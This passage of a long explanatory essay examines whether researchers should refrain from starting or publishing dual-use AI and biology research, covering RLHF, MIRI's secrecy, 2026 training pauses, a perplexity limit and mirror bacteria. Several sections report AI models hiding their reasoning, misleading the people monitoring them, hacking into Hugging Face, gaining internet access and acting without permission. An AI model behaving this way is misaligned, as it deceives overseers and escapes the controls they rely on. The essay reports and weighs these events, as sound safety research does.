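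On November 24, 2026, the news site Axios published a more general warning, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). It reports that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be released safely. Mills's sources said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. Employees disagreed about whether the companies could solve these problems, and some wanted them to stop training new models.

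Axios based its account on more than two dozen unnamed sources. Readers cannot tell how senior the sources are, how many saw the tests themselves or whether several were describing the same incident. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a reporter. Infobae and IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* add little confirmation because they mostly repeat what Axios reported.

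Some of it fits what the companies have said publicly. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already written that the company could rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning. OpenAI has also acknowledged the Hugging Face incident. The most serious claims, about how the newest models behaved in tests, are still hard for outsiders to check. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, responded that the public should hear directly from the employees, and testimony in their own names would be better evidence.

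The companies have talked publicly about what their unreleased models can do. Mills mentions that an Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old, and that an OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. Rivals can learn directly from such announcements that there is something to find, whereas Flerov had to infer it from missing papers.

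One option under discussion is for Anthropic and OpenAI to stop releasing their most advanced models and use them only internally. As of late November, neither company had said it would do this. It would keep the models away from criminals, but the companies' staff would still be working with systems they might not be able to control. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility starts in training and includes how it uses models itself. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

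Limiting who has access to a model reduces theft and misuse. It does much less to prevent harm that the model itself might cause, because that harm can begin during testing, before the company decides whether to release the model. A company that wants to avoid this danger has to act before or during training. For example, the Anthropic spokesperson said that the company had delayed a recent model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, to allow for more security.

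## Does the rule make sense for research meant to make AI safer?

Better security gives a company more time, but someone still has to work out how to make its models safe. Kosoy's advice is hardest to follow in that research. A model that follows instructions more reliably is safer in one respect, but it is also more useful, so more people will pay for it and its developer can afford to train a stronger one. An alignment researcher who refused to start anything that might advance capabilities would have very little to work on.

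### Training from human feedback

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose the better of two answers or actions, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The developers then train the main system to produce what the second model rates highly.

OpenAI and DeepMind's safety team developed an early version of the method, which trains an AI system on human choices. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives safety as the reason for the work. People who write down a goal for an AI system often get it slightly wrong, and a system that pursues the wrong goal may behave dangerously. In one test, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers had also spent two hours writing a formula for the backflip, but it produced a less elegant one.

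OpenAI described this as typical of its safety team's work. At DeepMind, Leike, Martic and Legg saw publication as part of the purpose of safety research. They wrote in *Learning through human feedback* (2017) that AI safety research needs to be open and collaborative so that good practices spread.

A careful reader could already have seen that the method might also advance capabilities. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) reported that it made human oversight practical for the most advanced systems of the time. OpenAI mentioned that systems trained on feedback sometimes did better than those trained on the usual reward. Companies were likely to want a method with both advantages.

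RLHF, a safety technique, improved ChatGPT, a product that intensified the race to build more powerful AI. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with RLHF and credited the technique with substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs. It released ChatGPT in November 2022. By January 2023 ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users, and Google and Microsoft were soon competing to release chatbots of their own.

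### Whether it did net harm

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI and led the team for part of that time. He defended the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), arguing that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have tried the basic solutions. Several more ambitious proposals also use the same ingredients as RLHF. He did not think all RLHF research was automatically good, and wanted researchers to show that each project addressed an important failure.

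Christiano thought safety research did little harm by speeding up AI. Safety researchers are a small part of the field and are not trying to speed it up, so they should account for little of its progress. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He also thought that holding back would have caused trouble later, because if people underestimate AI for longer, they invest less at first but catch up more abruptly when they notice their mistake.

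A commenter disagreed strongly, estimating that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as about $10 billion of investment would have, mostly because of RLHF. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI had trained it to converse with users and made it much easier to try, and because few people had realised how good language models had become. He thought OpenAI could have got a similar effect by training the model on examples of good conversations.

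The two disagreed less than it first seemed. The commenter put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so the disputed $10 billion was only 2–5% of it. Christiano then guessed that powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. The commenter guessed 8 to 16 weeks and worried even more about the number of companies joining the race. All these numbers are guesses, and the ones for ChatGPT cover the effects of much more than RLHF.

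RLHF's contribution is hard to isolate. OpenAI trained one model on examples that people rated highly and a later one with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the later model was modestly better, but OpenAI may also have changed the training data between the two.

Another commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that Christiano's work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and otherwise did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters even when it is inevitable, and that any harm has to be compared with the benefits.

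That reply makes the case depend on how safety researchers used the extra time. Christiano had hoped to build on RLHF with methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. He admitted in the comments that these methods needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. Researchers could therefore have worked on something else until companies developed RLHF for their own reasons. He found this the most convincing argument that his work had achieved little.

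### A rule based on ratios

A commenter on Kosoy's post proposed that a team should publish a result that advances both safety and capabilities only if its ratio of safety to capability progress is higher than the average for all future research. The commenter reasoned that things go well if safety research makes enough progress before capability research produces very powerful AI. The rule uses a ratio because nobody knows how much progress of either kind is needed.

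In an invented example, the world produces 10 units of safety and 100 units of capability a year. A result worth 1 unit of safety saves a tenth of a year of safety research, or about five weeks. The table compares those five weeks with the time lost because the same result advances capabilities.

| Safety added | Capability added | Safety goal comes sooner by | Powerful AI comes sooner by | Time gained for safety |
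|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5.2 weeks | 2.1 weeks | 3.1 weeks |
| 1 | 10 | 5.2 weeks | 5.2 weeks | None |
| 1 | 20 | 5.2 weeks | 10.4 weeks | −5.2 weeks |

The rule is fairly lenient. In this example, average research adds ten times as much capability as safety, so a team may publish a result that adds nine times as much.

Kosoy agreed with the rule for a single result, but thought it could mislead a team that expects to produce more results. Suppose the world outside the team still produces 10 units of safety and 100 of capability a year, and the team normally adds 10 of each. One year the team gets an unusual result worth 1.5 units of safety and 10 of capability. The result's ratio of safety to capability is 0.15, which is higher than the outside world's 0.10, so under the rule the team should publish.

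But with the team's own future work included, the yearly totals are 20 and 110, a ratio of about 0.18. Publishing would bring the safety goal 3.9 weeks closer and powerful AI 4.7 weeks closer, a net loss of almost a week for safety work. Because powerful AI would arrive sooner, the team would have less time to produce its normal results, which are much better. Including the team's future work matters only if the team does a large share of all safety research. It also makes the rule somewhat circular, as Kosoy noted, because the team's future average depends on what it decides to publish.

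Kosoy's other correction concerns luck. Suppose powerful AI is four years away and safety research still needs 60 units of progress. At an average of 10 units a year, it would produce 40 on average, so it will probably fail. But if the yearly amounts are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, there is about a 16% chance of reaching 60 in time.

Suppose a team publishes a result worth one average year of research, 10 units of safety and 100 of capability. Safety research then needs another 50 units in three years. The expected shortfall is still 20 units, but there is one year fewer in which progress could beat the average, so the chance of success falls from 16% to about 12%. To keep it at 16%, the result would have to add about 12.7 units of safety.

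So people who expect things to go badly should set a higher bar for publishing a result. Those who expect safety research to succeed should set a slightly lower one, since a shorter race leaves less time for bad luck. Kosoy believes that most of the wider AI community's work is actively harmful, so she should set a high bar.

The main difficulty is measuring how much sooner a result would bring powerful AI and how much time it would gain for safety research. In the argument about RLHF, people who knew the work well gave estimates of the first number that differed severalfold, and they gave no matching estimate of the second. They could not have applied the rule even with years of hindsight. A team deciding whether to start has to guess both numbers for a result it doesn't have yet.

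### Thinking first and deciding later

This kind of guess may be hardest in theoretical work. In a 2018 account of its plans, MIRI, the non-profit that developed logical induction, gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound, so the user knows how large the error could be. It makes the calculation more trustworthy but no faster. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to discovering machine-learning methods that can.

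MIRI wanted a theory that would let people build powerful AI systems they could understand and direct. If the theory turned out to be like interval arithmetic, MIRI should spread it as widely as possible, but if it was more like probability theory, publishing it might help others build dangerous systems. It might take five or ten years to find out which it was.

MIRI adopted a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the organisation unless someone decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. Had MIRI followed Kosoy's advice, it might instead have avoided any project that looked too much like probability theory.

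MIRI said one reason for its policy was that researchers needed not to have "walls within their own heads". If a researcher must be able to publish every idea she has, she will avoid dangerous ideas, but also those she hasn't had time to check. Suppose 5 of her next 100 ideas are dangerous, but 50 would each take several days to clear. She may abandon all 50, including some that would have been valuable. Under MIRI's policy, she could explore them with colleagues and decide later whether to publish.

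MIRI's evidence was that researchers at closed retreats reported thinking more freely and having wider-ranging discussions. These reports came from people inside the organisation that chose the policy, and retreats differ from ordinary work in other ways besides confidentiality. MIRI later wrote that good retreats probably get much of their energy from being new and short. Still, the concern is plausible, and it applies to Kosoy's advice as well as to open publication, since a researcher who must judge every project before starting may also avoid anything uncertain.

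MIRI expected the policy to be expensive:

- It would be harder to attract researchers and to find out, by working with them, who was good.
- Researchers elsewhere would get fewer useful ideas from MIRI, and collaboration with them would suffer.
- Visitors and outside scholars could give less feedback.
- Donors would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved support.
- Keeping secrets would take time and strain relationships.

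MIRI planned to work on the recruitment problem. It was not very worried about slowing down other researchers, because it thought its early ideas were of little use to them. It expected to face the other drawbacks in full.

### MIRI's result

MIRI (2020) reported in December that the research its leaders had been most excited about, which they started in 2017, had "largely failed". Its director, Nate Soares, meant that neither he nor co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue the project or moved to something else.

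Critics of secrecy can point out that outsiders might have found a serious flaw earlier. But Soares did not know whether the research failed because of poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or a mistake in the underlying theory. MIRI had been trying to replace the foundations of modern machine learning with something easier to understand, and most projects that ambitious fail whether or not they are public.

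One failed project can be very weak evidence that secrecy did harm. Suppose projects like this fail 90% of the time when they are open and 95% of the time when secrecy makes them worse. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that secrecy was harmful should raise that to only about 51% after seeing the project fail. The failure would be much stronger evidence if open projects failed only half the time.

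Lack of money does not seem to have been the problem. MIRI had received more than $6 million in support by the time of the announcement and did not hold its usual winter fundraiser. It was also doing other research, most of it private. The public work it found most interesting that year included a theory by Kosoy and a colleague about how a system can reason when none of its hypotheses is exactly true. That project was too different from the secret work for a comparison to show what effect secrecy had.

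Outsiders still cannot examine most of the failed research. They might learn which approach to avoid if the theory was wrong, or someone else might succeed with it if MIRI only carried it out badly. The secrecy also makes it harder to find out whether withholding the research was a mistake.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher, left MIRI in 2017, before it announced the policy but when it was already becoming more secretive. She wrote in 2021 that MIRI had told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, in case the answer revealed a secret project. They were supposed to talk to an executive, who could connect people with similar interests. If so, some researchers lost feedback from their own colleagues, in addition to the losses MIRI expected from outside. Other people close to MIRI disputed parts of her wider account, and one person's experience can't show how well the later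 policy worked.

### Should alignment researchers stop publishing?

In 2024 the alignment researcher Tamsin Leake asked people to stop publishing ideas and research about AI, and to share them only privately with trusted alignment researchers. Leake argues that far more people are trying to build very powerful AI than to make it safe, and that the builders have more money, so they will usually get more out of any published insight. Leake also argues that safety research needs more steps that must happen one after another, so speeding up both kinds of work does not help them equally.

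Leake thought that discussing an idea can do harm even when the idea is already well known. If an idea is 85% of the way to being fully known, people can still avoid pushing it to 87%. One post might have only a tiny effect, but Leake thought it would nearly always be in the wrong direction.

This goes further than Kosoy's position, which expected researchers to publish most results until a single group could plausibly build safe, very powerful AI. It also requires a way to share work privately, and Leake acknowledged that none existed. For now, Leake advised researchers to keep their ideas to themselves, or to stop thinking about AI if they found that too difficult. Leake conceded that this would make alignment harder, but argued that the current openness was worse.

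Beren Millidge, who used to work at Conjecture, argued that secrecy hurts safety research more than it hurts capability research. He thought people who worry about hazardous ideas imagine a genius solving alignment alone, when most sciences progress through many people building on one another's work. Making AI safe would take an understanding of how neural networks learn, a great deal of software, and agreements between countries, and a small group is unlikely to provide all of these.

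In his view, a circle of trusted experts would not solve this problem, because it would soon have too many requests to judge and would leave out most of the people with good ideas. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest and helped start the current AI boom. If only the experts of 2012 had been allowed to see later advances, most of the people who have since contributed to the field could never have entered it.

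Capability researchers share most of their work and can quickly test whether an idea is useful. Safety researchers are fewer and often get slower feedback. Millidge concluded that withholding results deprives them of an advantage they badly need. His argument is weaker against Leake than it first appears, because openness helps both groups if they read the same papers, and the larger group may still gain more.

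Others replied to Millidge that a few compact ideas can matter more than all the work that follows. Shannon's information theory may be one, since the many engineers who later applied it needed the idea first. A small group could therefore find something worth hiding even if most progress comes from large numbers of people. The counterargument was that modern AI grew mainly through more data and computing power, and that practice advanced well ahead of theory. That makes a short theoretical insight less likely to transform the field, but doesn't rule it out.

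Millidge would withhold an idea only if researchers had strong evidence that it advances capabilities more than a typical paper at a leading conference and that it works in large systems. The idea should also be new to the field and have no particular value for safety. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies the brain, thought these conditions would miss some of the most dangerous ideas. In a world with aeroplanes but no rockets, a new rocket fuel would not improve any existing aircraft, so it would look useless until someone had the other parts of a rocket.

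Byrnes also emphasised that it matters who makes a claim. Hardly anyone will listen to a stranger who claims to know the next big change in AI, even if the claim is correct, but a famous researcher who makes the same claim and has working code could redirect a large part of the field.

Byrnes preferred to decide case by case, but warned that researchers get almost no feedback on these decisions. A researcher who publishes a dangerous idea, for example, may never learn that a company used it, so someone can be bad at recognising hazardous ideas for years without noticing. Byrnes wrote that he often found his own decisions stressful and would never know if they were right.

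Researchers could get a little feedback by keeping a private, dated list of the ideas they withhold and why. After five years, they could check which ideas others had published and whether those had mattered. This would show whether they had been withholding ideas that others were about to find, but it would tell them much less about the ideas nobody else found.

Byrnes suggested a simpler approach for one common case, where an idea would advance AI if correct and companies would have to discover it on the way to very powerful AI. An alignment researcher can keep thinking about the idea in private, work publicly on something else, and return to it openly once somebody publishes it. If the idea is wrong, keeping it private does no harm. But safety work based on the idea starts later, when there may be little time left for it.

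### Publishing tests and dangerous examples

The largest AI developers still publish some kinds of safety research, including interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Leake gave interpretability as an example of research that OpenAI would use to build more powerful systems. Others have also worried that a developer who understands a model better may find ways to improve it. Anthropic nevertheless released free tools in May 2025 for tracing how openly available models reach their answers. A small group that now withholds a minor improvement to such tools is unlikely to delay more powerful systems by much.

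Safety researchers also build misaligned models on purpose, to study bad behaviour before it appears in a more powerful system. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano recommends making such examples, including models that behave well until they have a chance to misbehave. A commenter worried that the most realistic examples would need the same abilities that will make future systems dangerous, so building them would advance capabilities.

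That concern depends heavily on the model. In 2025 Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues published *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, along with their training data and models that give harmful answers after narrow training. Some had about half a billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. Anyone can study them, and they are far too weak to do much that a person could not. A company that deliberately made its most powerful model deceptive would have a much better reason to withhold the result.

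Tests for dangerous capabilities are a harder case. A model that refuses to help with a crime may still be able to. Testers therefore use elicitation, which means trying different requests, tools or further training to bring out everything the model can do. They may wrongly conclude that a model is safe if they skip this step, but elicitation may also reveal a method that criminals could use on the same model.

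The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) sets out research priorities that more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed at an April 2025 conference. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as several governments. They thought companies and countries could have an interest in telling one another when they find that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse, so that everyone can prepare. But they warned that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share.

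This distinction is useful, but a developer often needs the method to fix the problem. The *Singapore Consensus* mentions a system that gave dangerous instructions when users wrote their requests in an unusual code. People discovered this weakness only after the system was released. If a tester had told the developer only that the system was unsafe, the developer would not have known what to repair. The tester would have had to explain the method privately and wait for a fix before telling anyone else. Other companies might also need the details, since the same trick could work on their models.

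The contributors also call for researchers to start more work on reliable elicitation, even though parts of it may be too sensitive to publish. This is a good exception to Kosoy's advice, because a small number of developers can use the methods without making them public, and a developer that cannot tell what its model can do may release something dangerous by mistake. A university group with no access to unreleased models and no agreement with a developer has a much weaker reason to start the same project.

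## Have laboratories or whole fields agreed not to start?

A university group that turns down such a project usually decides alone, and its decision binds nobody else. Companies, funders and entire fields have sometimes made wider commitments about dangerous research, but most were to pause the work or not to publish it.

A company that doesn't publish a training method can still use it in its products, and an employee can still take it to a rival. A company that pauses its research keeps what it has already learned and usually intends to resume. A company that never starts has nothing to use or leak. People often describe all three as holding back, which makes not starting look more common than it is.

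### What AI companies have stopped publishing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much research it published. It left the model's size, training data and training method out of its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later.

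Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally didn't publish research that makes AI systems better at all sorts of tasks, because it did not want to speed up progress. It decides case by case whether to publish other work. A company that cared only about competition would adopt much the same policy, since the results that would most speed up the field are also the ones its rivals would most want. Decisions that put a company at a disadvantage are better evidence of its motives. Anthropic says it trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT first and won most of the early users.

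Google DeepMind seems to restrict publication mainly for competitive reasons. The Financial Times reported in April 2025, based on interviews with current and former researchers, that the company had tightened its internal vetting and put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers said it had become harder to publish anything that rivals could exploit or that made the company's Gemini models look bad. Withholding unflattering results could make AI less safe, because outsiders would learn less about a model's weaknesses.

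None of these policies stops a company from starting a project, and a company with a six-month publication embargo can use the result during those six months.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training after its models hacked into Hugging Face in July. In August it said it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it tested the security of its research environments and extended its monitoring. It also put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it did smaller experiments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* connects these steps to early evidence that a model called Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability.

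OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) already required adequate safeguards before release for a system at the lower "High" level, and during development as well for one at the Critical level. Requiring safeguards during development is much closer to Kosoy's advice than a rule about releases. But OpenAI still has to build something before it can find out which level it has reached. It lifted the hold on its largest run at the end of August.

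OpenAI paused training again in September, after one of its systems gained access to the internet. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, say in *People must remain in control of the future* that this pause came "at a real competitive cost". That month OpenAI also cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems told a newspaper that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to act without permission, as quoted in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The cancellation did not end the research, since OpenAI still hopes to train later models from the same base.

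On September 29 OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning that discuss safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write them for aircraft and nuclear plants. If a company had to complete one before every large training run, some runs would never begin. But *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, quotes OpenAI as calling safety cases "an aspirational north star", which is a goal rather than a requirement for each run.

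By November OpenAI had turned part of this goal into a procedure. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and then to use by outsiders. Training belongs to the research stage, so these reviews mainly apply to models that already exist. But the company now trains its most capable models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out to find gaps.

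Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company would wait until January to begin pretraining its next model. It had planned to begin in November, and he put the delay at six weeks or more. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company with a three-month lead, for example, a six-week delay would use up half of it.

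Outsiders cannot easily check this. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date. But it also notes that the prospectus Anthropic filed in October for its public share sale mentioned a delay of "more than a month". A false statement there could have legal consequences, so the company probably did delay something. The filing is weaker evidence of why, since a company may have several reasons for a delay.

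Amodei also announced that after training any model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research aimed at making later models more capable. This rule prevents the company from starting a type of work, though only briefly. Safety research is exempt, so Anthropic has to decide which projects count as safety. Training from human feedback, for example, would have been hard to classify.

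Neither company intends to stop for good. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he thinks safe AI is possible. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He wants Anthropic to lead the industry and show rivals that responsible practices are affordable. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that a company trying to lead also pushes its rivals to go faster, and that this does more harm than good if even the best practices are inadequate.

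OpenAI has come closest to renouncing a whole type of research. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company's statement on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. OpenAI said that a fully autonomous version was not happening and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". But the company can automate a little more of its research each month without ever starting a project called recursive self-improvement, so to keep the promise it would have to say how much automation is too much.

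### A limit that companies could agree on

A number would make such a promise easier to keep. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a short piece of text) in material it has not seen. Log-perplexity is the average of −log p over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gives the correct next token. A lower number means better prediction.

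Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on its internal code. The second column converts them into the typical probability (a geometric average) that a model assigns to the correct token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What Pachocki associates with this score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 could reason usefully in steps |
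| 0.76 | 47% | A later model began producing groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown, but he expects major new abilities |

Nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki thinks a sudden success like the one in mathematics could happen in pretraining research, perhaps as early as 2027, and that alignment work would probably not keep up. He therefore wants developers to agree on a score that none of them will exceed until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. One such milestone would be a replacement for reading a model's written reasoning, a method that is becoming less reliable.

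Perplexity is useful for deciding whether to start a training run because developers can often predict a large model's score, even though they can't foresee what the model will be able to do. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final score on its internal code from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. A company could therefore estimate whether a planned run would cross the agreed limit and, if so, not start it.

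Critics doubt that perplexity measures the right thing. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the company developed reasoning models such as o1. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki concedes that perplexity does not reflect gains from reasoning, and wants the limit to use other measurements as well.

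Scores are also hard to compare between companies because each company's software divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If the first divides the passage into 120 tokens, its score is 1.00. If the second divides it into 160, its score is 0.75, and it looks far more advanced than GPT-4 although it is no better than the first. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) warns that this would make Anthropic's models seem closer to a limit than OpenAI's, since Anthropic uses more tokens per word.

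Microsoft showed that companies can get round this. It had access to OpenAI's test data and used the same tokens, so it could report a directly comparable score of 0.819 for one of its own models. Its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that other companies could measure loss per byte of text instead of per token. They would also need shared test data that none of them had trained on.

Pachocki had to weigh whether to publish these figures, much as he would with any other hazardous result. He acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. The essay may also encourage the race it is meant to slow, because every rival can now see that a breakthrough in mathematics came at about 0.76. Publishing was probably right, since OpenAI had already announced the mathematical results, and other companies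 can hardly agree on a limit if they don't know how far anyone has progressed.

Laboratories have not yet agreed on a limit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki proposed neither a first limit nor a date. OpenAI had already suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that leading developers could agree on how fast AI capabilities may grow each year. *Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme that would begin only after somebody had built a dangerous model. If a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would stop related work and notify the others, who would also stop until they had adequate precautions.

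Altman and Brockman supported Pachocki's approach on November 30, a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports criticism that they didn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Amodei welcomed the perplexity measure but wants a law that would let public agencies or licensed testers block training. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. A law would bind companies that refuse to join a voluntary agreement, at least in the country that passed it.

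### Mirror bacteria

A clearer example comes from biology, where the field turned away from mirror bacteria before anyone had built one. Many molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, and living things normally use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create one. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence. The natural enemies of ordinary bacteria might not recognise mirror bacteria either.

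Some of the authors had worked towards making mirror cells. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had a US government grant to research them, but she abandoned the aim after discussing the risks with colleagues. She and others gave up a chance to study how life might work in another form and a possible way to manufacture mirror molecules cheaply.

The authors asked funders not to support work that aims to create a mirror bacterium, and called for discussion of the research that could lead to one. They still support research on mirror molecules made by ordinary chemistry. These molecules cannot reproduce, and they could make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

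The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria had to describe the danger publicly to persuade other researchers, which risked drawing attention to it. But they thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would take a great deal of money and skill to create. A warning that early gives the field years to respond and gives an attacker little to use.

Scientists discussed the warning further in 2025, at meetings in Paris, Manchester and elsewhere. That year UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells. These recommendations don't bind laboratories. Researchers also disagree about how early they should stop on the way to a mirror bacterium. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, would help drug developers but would also bring a mirror bacterium closer. OpenAI's promise about self-improvement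 raises the same difficulty, since most of the steps towards the outcome to be avoided are useful in themselves.

Three things made it easier for these biologists to agree. Few laboratories could have attempted the work, no company had a product that depended on it, and the organism would have threatened its makers as much as anyone else. None of these is true of a method that halves the cost of training an AI model. Hundreds of teams could look for it, and the first to find it would profit. So the mirror-life case shows that a field can give up a distant goal, but it doesn't show that a field would give up a goal its members badly want.

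In 1974, a group led by Paul Berg asked researchers around the world not to attempt certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Geneticists largely complied, even though they wanted to do the experiments. The pause lasted less than a year, and they had a plan for resuming the work. In February 1975, they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on precautions under which most of it could go ahead.

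### How the US government screens hazardous biology

A funder can make the decision for researchers by refusing to pay. A US government policy on dual-use biology, published in May 2024 to take effect a year later, requires scientists who want federal money to assess their own proposals first. They send any worrying proposal to a review committee at their institution, and the funding agency has to approve a plan for reducing the risk. Work that might create or strengthen a pathogen with pandemic potential also needs a review by the federal department concerned before it is funded.

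On May 5, 2025, the day before the 2024 policy took effect, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292. It ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China, and in others without adequate oversight. The term refers to experiments that make a disease-causing agent or toxin more harmful or easier to spread and could have serious consequences for society. The order also suspended such research in the United States until officials replaced the 2024 policy. They missed their 120-day deadline.

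| Type of work | Treatment | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Listed agents with listed types of risky outcome (2024 policy) | Review and a plan to reduce risk | Scientist, institution, funding agency |
| Possible creation of a pandemic pathogen (2024 policy) | Further review before funding | The above, plus the federal department |
| Dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States (2025 order) | Suspended until a new policy exists | Federal agencies, guided by the White House |
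| The same research in countries of concern (2025 order) | No federal money | Federal agencies, guided by the White House |

The two sets of rules differ in how they treat unexpected results. Under the 2024 policy, reviewers consider the results they can reasonably anticipate. The order also covers research that unintentionally produces a dangerous outcome. The Australian mousepox experiment would probably have passed review under the 2024 policy, because the researchers thought a lethal result unlikely. It might well have fallen under the order once the vaccinated mice died. A suspension at that point could have stopped further experiments, but the researchers would already have made the discovery.

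Scientists complained that the order's definition was too vague and could cover much ordinary disease research. *Nature* reported in July 2025 that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had suspended dozens of projects, some of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, so mistakenly stopping useful research on it could do serious harm. Other critics think the older system was too lenient. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, has long argued that an agency that neither funds nor performs the research should decide whether it goes ahead, since universities and funders both have an interest in approving it.

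All these rules depend mainly on federal money. A company that pays for its own experiments can often avoid them, although the order called for officials to propose a way to cover privately funded work too.

### A draft ban on some AI research

A treaty could also cover private research. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose one led by the United States and China. They work at MIRI, the non-profit that earlier kept most of its results private. They want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until somebody can build it safely, which they think could take decades.

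One draft proposal would prohibit training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. By the drafters' estimate, training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the 10^24 limit.

A limit on computing would become less effective if researchers kept finding better methods. If a new method halved the computing needed for training, a developer could legally build a model that had previously needed almost twice the limit. So Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on frontier AI, other work that makes AI generally more capable, and possibly the design of better AI chips. The restrictions would also cover research that makes the treaty harder to enforce, such as ways to train a model on many small, scattered computers.

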